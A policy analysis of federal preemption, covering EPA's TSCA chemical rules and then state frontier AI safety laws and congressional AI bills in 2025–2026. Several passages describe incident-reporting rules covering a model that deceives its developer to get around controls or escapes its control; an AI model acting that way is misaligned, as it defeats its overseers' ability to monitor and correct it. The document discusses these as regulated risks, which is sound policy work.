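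States can therefore restrict the solvent again. The pause will not stop them while EPA redoes its work, because the first ten chemicals are exempt. A state law that existed in 2024 but was preempted should become enforceable again without a new vote, since preemption suspends a state law and does not repeal it. A law passed between mid-2024 and September 2026 is less secure, because Section 18 forbids states to "establish" a restriction that EPA's rule overrides. A state would be wise to pass such a law again.

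Past sales are harder to resolve. Suppose a shop sold a state-banned product in 2025, when the federal rule overrode the ban. A prosecutor might argue that a vacated rule never had legal force, but the shop would have a strong defense that it relied on federal law at the time.

Manufacturers can also argue that the ruling restored some preemption. EPA's 2020 clearances of six uses would have blocked state restrictions on those uses, and the 2022 finding replaced them. When a court vacates an agency decision, the earlier decision usually comes back into effect. If that happened here, states could not restrict the six uses. The states would reply that EPA itself had withdrawn the clearances to reconsider them, and that the court has sent the question of risk back to the agency. The states' reply seems stronger, but the point appears untested.

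The same principle about earlier decisions should help consumers, because it ought to put the 2019 ban on methylene chloride paint removers back in force. But that ban does not cover commercial use, and most of the recorded deaths were of people at work. Hitchcock (2026), in *Court's methylene chloride decision leaves public health in danger*, a post from the advocacy group Toxic-Free Future, complains that the ruling sends EPA "back to the drawing board" after 12 years of work on the chemical.

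A court can also find a rule unlawful and leave it in place. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit sent back EPA's rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant and one of the five persistent chemicals, because it did not properly address exposure through waste, recycling and sewage. The parties had asked the court not to vacate the rule, so it stayed in effect, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend*. People keep the existing protection in such a case, but any override also continues, even though a court has found the rule too weak. (For decaBDE itself the override is doubtful, because Section 18 ties it to the scope of a risk evaluation and EPA did not have to make one.)

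For states, the worst outcome is a federal rule that EPA weakens but keeps, because the weaker rule overrides state law as firmly as the original did, whereas states can act again if a court vacates the rule. If EPA replaced its TCE ban with workplace controls, for example, a state could not restore the ban for the same uses unless an exception applied. EPA can also delay compliance without delaying the override, which begins when a rule takes effect. The November 2025 extension therefore gave companies more time to meet federal requirements without giving states more time to enforce their own.

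### Fees that expire and preemption that does not

EPA relies on manufacturers' fees to cover part of the cost of its chemical program. In October 2018 it set the fee at $1.35 million for each of the next 20 evaluations, about half of the $2.5 million or more that EPA had estimated for evaluating and regulating a single chemical.

EPA made it harder to collect fees by leaving out the companies that process chemicals, although the law allowed it to charge them. Denison described EPA's method of deciding which manufacturers should pay as a mess that bordered on "self-sabotage".

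The fee authority Congress gave EPA was due to expire in 2026. *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that a stopgap spending law, which President Trump signed on September 2, extended it only to December 11. If Congress does not act by then, EPA will lose the power to charge fees but keep all its duties and deadlines, and federal law will still override state law wherever EPA has taken final action. *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (Aidala, 2026), a post from the same firm, says Congress could still renew the fees before the end of the year, partly because they raise revenue.

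A shortage of money slows the program when it needs the most staff. In late 2026 EPA has to finish 16 evaluations, write rules for the chemicals it has found dangerous, revise rules that are under challenge, and respond to the Fifth Circuit.

Delay does limited damage to the states, but a tight budget could hurt them by giving EPA a practical reason to clear doubtful uses, which would block state restrictions on them. EPA can clear a use by finishing its evaluation. To restrict one, it must also write a rule and defend it in court, which has taken years. Nothing in EPA's record proves that a lack of staff has led it to clear doubtful uses.

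The expiry date also lets anyone who wants to amend TSCA attach the amendments to a bill that EPA needs Congress to pass. States that want to change Section 18 have no comparable opportunity, because preemption continues without a vote.

### The 2026 drafts

Early in 2026 committees in both chambers held hearings on draft bills that would have both renewed EPA's fees and amended TSCA. The House draft was meant to modernize the law, and the Senate draft focused on EPA's review of new chemicals. As the midterm elections approached, Congress postponed the amendments. Aidala thinks major changes are unlikely before the new Congress takes office in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers.

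The advocacy group EWG argued that the House draft could block stronger state rules even with Section 18 unchanged. How far Section 18 overrides state law depends on EPA's findings and rules, so Congress can change how much protection people receive by changing how EPA makes them. If Congress told EPA to judge risk more leniently and EPA then cleared 20 of the 47 uses of methylene chloride that it found dangerous in 2020, states would lose the power to restrict those 20 uses, and no federal restriction would replace theirs. If EPA still found a risk but wrote a weaker rule, states could not set stricter ones.

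The argument is sound, but it does not apply if Congress merely has EPA evaluate fewer uses. It also applies less to the Senate draft, because EPA's decisions on new chemicals do not override state bans. Faster review of new chemicals could expose people to more risk, but a state could still respond.

EPA and the courts can have the same effect without Congress. The Fifth Circuit has required the separate findings that EPA proposed in 2025 and rejected as unsupported the assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. If EPA redoes its work on methylene chloride this way, it may well clear more than the six uses it originally cleared, and each clearance would override state restrictions on that use.

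### The industry's reply

The industry's main reply is that EPA brought the defeat on itself. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies supported the challenge, arguing in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* that evaluating methylene chloride as a whole overstated its risk and that EPA had no authority for such sweeping bans. The Fifth Circuit largely agreed. In the industry's view, Congress promised companies an agency that would follow the evidence, and EPA broke that bargain by banning uses without showing that each one was dangerous.

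The ruling supports this objection, but the objection doesn't account for most of the danger EPA found. The 2020 evaluation judged each use separately, as the industry wanted, and still found that 47 of 53 posed an unreasonable risk. The finding on the whole chemical mattered most for the other six. For the 47, the dispute was mainly about how strict the restrictions had to be and whether EPA could assume that workers had no respirators. EPA could probably have kept many of the restrictions with a better-argued rule.

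A related complaint is that EPA's reviews are too broad. Its evaluation of methylene chloride covered everything from domestic manufacturing to consumer adhesives, and a review limited to the most dangerous uses would presumably take less time. EPA finished only one of its first 30 evaluations by the latest date the law allowed, so it has good reason to do less in each. But narrower reviews would also give manufacturers less preemption.

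The last reply is that the 2016 law has displaced little state law, and the evidence supports this. In the states' brief, New York described its bans on selling several products that contain methylene chloride, including some adhesives and graffiti removers. Maryland and New Jersey had similar rules, and several states required companies to report their use of the solvent. The states warned that final EPA action would preempt state law "in some instances", but they did not name any of their own rules that the 2024 rule had displaced. Some of the state rules probably fall under exceptions for older laws, air pollution rules or reporting duties.

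The 2016 law has displaced little state regulation, which is good evidence against the claim that it swept state protections away. That record is a weaker defense of the bargain, since the law displaced so little partly because EPA finished so little. It also leaves out any rules that state legislators never wrote because they expected a federal override, and nobody has counted those.

### Where the bargain fell short and where it held

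The bargain fell short in seven ways:

- **Lateness.** EPA finished one of the 30 evaluations in its first two groups by the latest legal date, and each of its five rules took more than three years to write.
- **Small coverage.** In ten years, five chemicals went all the way from evaluation to a final rule.
- **Fragile rules.** The first rule of this kind to reach a court decision lost, and people lost its protection with no federal replacement ready.
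- **Changes of policy.** Three administrations have carried out the law since 2016. EPA reversed its method of judging risk, stopped defending its own rule and began revising others, and states regained no authority when it did so.
- **Temporary funding.** Part of EPA's budget depends on a fee authority that can lapse, while preemption continues.
- **Early loss of state power.** During the pause, states gave up the right to restrict 20 chemicals in exchange for evaluations that had not begun to appear when it ended.
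- **No uniform market.** Manufacturers still face different state rules on most chemicals, because the lasting override covers so few.

The bargain held in several respects, and most of them concern the way Congress limited the override:

- **State power returned.** The pause ended on its legal deadline although EPA had missed its own, and the vacated rule no longer stops states from restricting methylene chloride.
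- **EPA's inaction preempted nothing permanently.** States can still restrict the 17 evaluated chemicals for which EPA has never issued a rule, apart from any use it has formally cleared.
- **Older state rules survived.** California and Massachusetts can keep expanding their older programs, and restrictions from before April 2016 remain in force.
- **EPA did more than before.** It completed 22 evaluations and restricted asbestos and four solvents.
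- **The public could enforce deadlines.** The court-ordered schedule for the last ten evaluations from the 2019 group came out of a lawsuit over missed deadlines.

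## Which state frontier AI laws are at stake, and who has tried to override them?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI safety. California's took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027. All three require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. None bans a model or sets a minimum level of safety for models. Since May 2025, members of Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws without first creating a federal safety standard for frontier models. None of these attempts has displaced any of the three laws.

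### Who the three laws cover

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect three months later, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act copy SB 53's main definitions almost word for word.

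Under these definitions, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

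The laws address "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. It excludes discrimination, privacy and most other subjects of state AI legislation.

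### What developers must do

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write and publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the statute, lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. The developer chooses the content but must follow what it wrote, and the state can fine it if it doesn't.

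This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, since a vague promise is hard to break. Developers can also change their frameworks. They must publish any materially changed version and their reasons within 30 days, but no state official can reject the change.

A developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an old one. Every report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Normally every three months, they must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models.

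Developers must report serious incidents to the state in confidence. California gives them 15 days after they discover the incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours after they learn enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, all three states require developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a developer that loses its most dangerous model to a foreign government may have nothing to report under this heading. But even if nobody is hurt, a developer must report when a model deceives it to get around controls, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

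California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers and require large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports. New York's act has no whistleblower section. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until they have filed a statement of who owns and runs the company and paid a share of the program's costs. This requirement comes closest to a license, but neither statute lets officials refuse a filing because a model is dangerous.

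### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026, after the state House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate passed it 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk, a trade news site. The act's main addition is that, from January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act's framework and disclosure requirements.

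The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes rules meant to keep the auditor independent. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can require it to read them on site and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

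The auditor checks whether the company did what the act and its own framework require, so an audit could find full compliance with a weak framework. Audits would still make it harder for a company to publish an impressive framework and then ignore it. That possibility is the main weakness of a disclosure law that relies on companies' own accounts.

### Penalties and enforcement

The three laws compare as follows:

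| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Company filing | No | Every two years | Every year |
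| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Where reports go | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Who can sue for the fines | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. The fines for breaking the publication and reporting rules apply only to large developers. The attorney general could not seek them from a smaller company that trained a frontier model, even though it would have to publish a basic report and disclose incidents.

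Earlier versions of both laws set maximum fines ten times higher. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million and limited most kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy Committee. The original RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after the technology industry lobbied against it. She signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it.

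Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced most of the original bill with California's model. The industry therefore won substantial concessions from states without help from Congress.

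### When a federal rule can stand in for a state one

All three laws let a developer follow a federal rule in place of a state one, but the state decides whether the federal rule is good enough. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The federal document must also be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, but it does not have to require reports to California.

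Once the office has designated a federal rule, a developer can satisfy California's incident-reporting requirement by declaring that it will follow that rule. A developer that then breaks the federal rule also breaks California law. If the federal rule stops meeting the conditions, the office must withdraw the designation, and the state requirement applies again. Under TSCA, by contrast, an EPA rule keeps overriding state law even after EPA weakens it.

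Including guidance documents matters because federal guidance is usually voluntary. If CAISI published a guide to reporting AI incidents and California designated it, a company that had chosen to rely on the guide could face a state penalty for not following it.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a clause that works in much the same way and also covers only incident reporting. It additionally requires a developer using the federal route to send New York a copy of each report when it sends the original to federal authorities, so the state would still learn of incidents if those authorities did nothing with the reports.

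The Illinois clause covers the whole act and is harder to satisfy. The federal rule must require equivalent incident reporting, address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the state's, and require independent audits at least as strict. The state would have to designate any federal rule that met these conditions. A developer would then comply with the Illinois act "to the extent" that the developer met the federal standard. That wording leaves some doubt about whether duties with no federal counterpart, such as the annual company filing, would still apply.

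No federal statute exists yet for the states to designate. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute on a bill-tracking site, also includes a provision that the law does not apply where federal law preempts it. California gave up nothing by including this provision, because the Supremacy Clause would have the same effect without it.

### One standard or a patchwork?

Lawyers who advise AI companies disagree about whether these three laws amount to a patchwork. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act as adding to a patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds a common regulatory template, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws essentially a national framework. Lawmakers estimate that the three states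 account for about 40 percent of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) of Capitol News Illinois.

For now, the texts of the laws support the second view. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and model reports. A developer could comply with all three states' laws by publishing one framework, reporting every incident within 72 hours and hiring the auditor that Illinois requires, though the laws do create extra paperwork.

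Supporters of preemption can reply that this agreement may not last. New York's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, and California must review its definitions every year. Illinois's audit already departs from the template, and any of the other 47 states could pass a different law. California and Illinois apparently see merit in this argument, because both acts bar cities from regulating the same subject.

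The three laws' shared approach also has some support from a think tank that usually favors light regulation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### The 2025 moratorium

None of the three frontier laws existed when the House passed its ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025. Under the House text, states could have passed them but not enforced them until 2035.

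The moratorium was part of a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority, so Republicans did not need Democratic votes. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort in the Senate. Bullock recounts that the moratorium's supporters renamed it a "temporary pause", shortened it from ten years to five and exempted generally applicable laws, meaning laws that do not single out AI. They also limited it to states that accepted new funds from a federal broadband program.

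The 99-to-1 Senate vote that removed the moratorium in July 2025 overstates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted to remove it once the effort had failed, but the changes to the moratorium had not won over enough senators.

Bullock also objects that the moratorium is too broad. Even the airline law of 1978 did not override state laws on matters such as airport zoning and lost luggage. Bullock compares the moratorium to barring the states from regulating electricity soon after its invention, which would have required the federal government to license electricians.

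### The defense bill

On November 20, 2025, congressional Republicans tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress passes every year. They had not published the text when Bullock wrote about it four days later, so legislators outside the negotiations could not tell what it would override.

Unlike the reconciliation bill, the defense bill needed 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which required the support of at least seven Democrats. Bullock expected the attempt to fail, and the defense bill became law in December 2025 without an AI preemption clause.

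### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump then turned to the executive branch. In December 2025 he signed an order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so it told federal agencies to challenge them in court, withhold money and look for powers that Congress had already granted. Most of this work was due by March 11, 2026. Andy Jung of the advocacy group TechFreedom described the results as of June 22, 2026, for the Washington Legal Foundation:

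| Agency | Task | Result by June 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Set up on January 9; joined a lawsuit against Colorado in April |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state laws and make those states ineligible for certain broadband money | Published neither |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws | Waiting for Commerce to act |
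| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when its power over deceptive business practices preempts state AI laws | No statement, although it promised one "very soon" in April |

The task given to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bears most directly on SB 53, because a federal disclosure standard could replace the state's. But an agency can preempt state law only within the powers Congress has given it. The FCC's powers concern communications, so a rule on how AI developers manage catastrophic risk would face an obvious legal challenge.

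The Justice Department's one success came against the Colorado AI Act, which regulates "high-risk" AI systems and is not a frontier safety law. On April 9, 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop Colorado from enforcing the act. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court blocked enforcement three days after that, and Colorado legislators then worked on a narrower replacement.

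The order has therefore had some effect, but Colorado backed down almost immediately, so the case is weak evidence of how a lawsuit against SB 53 would go. Jung also points out that the government can challenge only one law at a time, must show that each is unlawful, and relied on a private company to start this case.

The threat of lawsuits and lost funding did not stop new frontier laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act soon after Trump issued the order, and Illinois passed its stricter act the following summer.

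### The White House framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House returned to Congress with four pages of recommendations, asking it to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" on AI. States would keep their generally applicable laws but could not regulate AI development or penalize developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security, counts frontier safety laws among the main targets and says the recommendations would place duties on AI developers only in the area of child safety.

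The article also criticizes the phrase "undue burden". Courts use a similar test to decide whether a state law interferes too much with interstate commerce, but they weigh the burden against the law's local benefits. The White House version leaves out the benefits, so a court might strike down a useful law merely because it was costly to follow.

Limiting the ban to AI development would not make it easier to apply. For example, a state might require a company to check its training data for bias before releasing a model to consumers. Such a rule would regulate both how the company develops the model and the conditions for selling it.

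The White House treats development separately because AI development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. Bullock partly agrees and thinks the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier development, but he would limit preemption to the subjects that a federal law actually covers. Just Security's article similarly objects that AI's national importance is a reason for Congress to regulate it, but does not show that states should stop before Congress has done so.

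### What the companies asked for

OpenAI asked the federal government in March 2025 to override burdensome state laws, but a year later it and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to suburban Chicago's Daily Herald. These positions are compatible because a company may want a single federal rule and still prefer that states copy each other until it gets one. The Illinois act also gives companies a way to follow federal rules instead if Congress ever requires equivalent audits.

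Anthropic has taken a narrower position. Jung quotes its view that preemption should be "construed narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority". xAI has gone furthest in the other direction by suing a state.

The two sides are also spending on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges, wants one national framework to replace separate state laws. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which opposes preemption unless Congress adopts stronger safeguards.

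The industry's public arguments have also changed. According to Just Security's article, companies first argued that states needed no new laws because existing law already covered AI. When states passed new laws anyway, industry advocates asked Congress to preserve only generally applicable laws. Meanwhile, developers facing lawsuits over suicides and violence linked to chatbots argue that product liability law does not apply, because a chatbot is a service, and that they owe users no duty of care. Courts may reject those defenses, but if they accept them and Congress also preempts AI-specific laws, some injured people may have no remedy. This is a serious objection to preserving only general laws.

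### How state officials replied

Governors and attorneys general of both parties opposed the moratorium. In May 2025, 40 attorneys general wrote to Congress against it, compared with the nine to twelve who signed letters during the chemical negotiations. In June, despite Republican support for preemption in Washington, 17 Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop the moratorium.

Other state officials have defended their laws as a response to federal inaction. In his signing statement for SB 53, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom said that California has a role in shaping AI policy elsewhere, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

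California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI on November 15, 2026 over cybersecurity incidents, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). A state can sue a company for misleading the public under its ordinary consumer protection law, which both the amended moratorium and the White House framework would have left in place. Neither would have protected a claim under SB 53's own ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, because SB 53 applies only to AI.

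## What have Congress's AI bills offered in exchange for preemption?

In June 2026, the main House proposal on frontier AI would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. In return, it offered published safety plans, licensed auditors and $100 million a year for CAISI. By December 4, the three serious frontier bills before Congress proposed giving the federal government more power, including the power to block a dangerous model, while leaving stronger state laws in force. Congress has passed none of these proposals.

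### The Great American AI Act draft

In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft called the Trump America AI Act. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that it would override at least some state AI laws and preserve some state consumer protection powers. Republicans could not pass such a bill through the Senate without Democratic votes. Bullock recounts that Representative Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before persuading Representative Trahan.

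The two sponsors of the Great American AI Act published it as a discussion draft on June 4. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they argued that AI would be governed one way or another, and that Congress had to decide whether to build a clear national framework for it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) borrows heavily from SB 53. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. Frontier developers would have to publish a report with each new model and tell CAISI about serious safety incidents within 15 days.

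The federal version is stronger than SB 53 in some respects. Each day of a violation counts separately, so a $1 million fine could become $30 million in a month. The Commerce Department could also set the "minimum quality" of the documents. Bullock gives the example of xAI, whose published framework complies with SB 53 but describes the company's practices only in cursory terms. Commerce could demand a better framework, which California cannot do.

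The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the definitions and finds the draft broader than the state laws in some ways and narrower in others. The draft counts the theft of a model as an incident even if nobody is hurt. But it leaves out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, which the state laws include. It also exempts any company with revenue of $50 million or less, while the state laws require at least a basic report from every frontier developer.

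The draft's auditing section goes further than any state law. Large developers would have to hire a CAISI-licensed auditor, called an independent verification organization, to audit them every six months. Unlike an Illinois auditor, a federal one would also judge whether the company's safety framework is good enough. CAISI could revoke an auditor's license if models the auditor had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, which would give auditors a reason not to go easy on the companies that pay them.

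The auditors would apply a loose test, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Congress removed this kind of balancing from EPA's risk findings in 2016. In the AI draft, such balancing would let a developer justify a larger risk by pointing to a more useful model. The draft also protects licensed auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove willful misconduct. That would override state injury law for one group of defendants, although the preemption section does not displace state common law.

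The draft gives the government no power to stop a model's release. The government could fine a developer that hired no auditor or withheld records, but Bullock finds it unclear what would happen to one that hired an auditor, opened its records and then ignored the auditor's advice. A confidentiality clause might weaken enforcement further, because it forbids any government to regulate an activity using information about it that companies share with CAISI. The same section directs CAISI to refer problems found in audits to the Attorney General, and the draft does not reconcile the two provisions.

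The $100 million a year is an authorization for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money. CAISI could also charge fees to auditors and large developers and spend them without further approval.

In exchange, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law specifically regulating the development of an AI model. States would keep their generally applicable laws and their laws on what happens once a model is in use. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal incident and audit reports and sue companies for the federal fines, but a state suit would have to stop while the U.S. Attorney General pursued the same violation.

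The bar on state laws would expire after three years, on the same day as the federal duties. This improves on TSCA, whose fees can lapse while its preemption continues. But states would lose their authority on enactment, while developers would have a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors, and CAISI would have six months to set up a channel for incident reports. The public would therefore get at most two years of the main federal duties for three years of preemption. CAISI would also have no deadline for writing its rules for licensing auditors, so audits could be delayed further while the bar on state laws remained in force.

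### What "specifically regulating" would cover

Commentators soon disagreed about how much state law the draft would displace. Bullock called the preemption sweeping, while Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a newsletter essay in reply, called it extremely narrow. Both accept that the clause would cover the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

Bullock notes that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have little to guide them. The phrase is narrower than "related to", the wording of the airline law, but broader than "expressly regulates", the wording of the federal anti-spam law, which preempts a state law only if that law explicitly names the subject. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice. In the 2012 slaughterhouse case, the Supreme Court struck down a California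 ban on selling certain meat because in practice it regulated slaughterhouses. A state law that companies could obey only by changing how they train a model might be struck down for the same reason, even if its text concerned chatbots.

On this reading, the clause would almost certainly override several laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk:

- a Texas law that forbids developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material
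- California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data
- Colorado's SB 189, which regulates automated decisions about people
- some California privacy rules on automated decisions

State child safety laws for chatbots might fall as well.

Out of Control replies that Bullock repeatedly writes "AI development" where the draft refers to the development of an AI *model*. The draft defines a model as a set of numerical weights, and development as what a developer does to those weights before release. Most state laws regulate systems, the products that companies build on models. The Texas law does not allow penalties for undeployed systems. Colorado's law mostly covers companies that do not train models. Idaho's chatbot law places its duties on whoever offers the service, who can meet them with filters, parental controls and human review. It also says that a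 model's developer is not liable for an operator's violations. The newsletter concedes that the draft's preemption clause would probably preempt parts of AB 2013 and one of the California privacy rules.

Out of Control has the better argument about most laws already in force, because the definitions refer to models throughout. But the clause is wider than the newsletter suggests. It covers AI models of any size, and its definition of development includes fine-tuning, the further training that many businesses give to a model they did not build. Bullock's point about practical effect also holds for some laws that a state might write. If a state required that a model be unable to explain how to make a nerve agent even after a user had removed its filters, only training could achieve that, and a court could well treat the law as regulating model development.

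The clause's effect is also uncertain where its sponsors most wanted it to work. California's SB 53 requires a report when a developer releases a new model. The draft spares state laws on activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model, so California could have argued that the reporting requirement survived.

Roll Call reports that a document from Trahan's office listed California's AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data, and part of another California law, on watermarking AI content, as preempted. The draft's federal duties apply only to frontier developers and include no equivalent of the training-data summary for other developers. So even by its sponsors' account, the draft went beyond one-to-one preemption, which overrides state duties only where federal law replaces them with equivalent ones. Bullock would have accepted a one-to-one trade as "a very reasonable compromise"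 and thought that most AI safety advocates would have accepted it too or stayed neutral.

Bullock's larger worry is that states could not build on the three state frontier laws, which were meant as a foundation for later ones. Even if "specifically regulating" is read narrowly, no state could pass a stronger frontier law in 2027, 2028 or 2029, however much more dangerous the models became.

### How Democrats and safety groups received the draft

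Four other House members, two from each party, joined in releasing the draft. The House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The commission said the bill "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock found this odd, since no other bill then before Congress proposed as much federal oversight of frontier models.

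Representative Ted Lieu, a member of the House Democratic leadership, said there were "a lot of issues it does not cover". 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception* reports that Lieu promised a framework from the commission by the end of the year.

Safety groups objected mainly to the preemption clause. Before the draft appeared, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had begun running advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts against her position. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that the override would be a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and pointed to state laws on child safety and consumer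 protection. Bullock likewise argued that it makes little political sense to preempt laws with powerful supporters in exchange for a bill that does nothing for those supporters.

On paper, the draft offered workers more. One of its four titles covers jobs, mostly through training programs, forecasts, surveys and studies, along with new disclosures in layoff notices. A separate section protects whistleblowers, but only those who report a violation of federal law. Bullock considers this protection nearly worthless, because state law already covers such reports and some of the most serious dangers in AI development may be legal. Trahan's office indicated that it might fix this.

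The White House was another obstacle. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes it as skeptical of any approach that places strict requirements on companies. The sponsors therefore faced Democrats who thought the federal duties were too weak to justify preemption and an administration that thought they were too strong.

### The FRONTIER Act of July

On July 23 Obernolte introduced a new version, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's purpose as replacing a patchwork with uniform national standards. The sponsors kept the parts of the June draft that concern the Commerce Department and spent seven weeks revising them in response to comments, according to a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases.

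The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and sort developers by size:

- Any company that trains a frontier model would publish reports on its models and report serious incidents, now within 72 hours instead of 15 days.
- Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework, register with the government and undergo a yearly compliance audit.
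- Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed auditor to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, at least every six months.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks. The bill also restored deception by a model to the list of reportable incidents.

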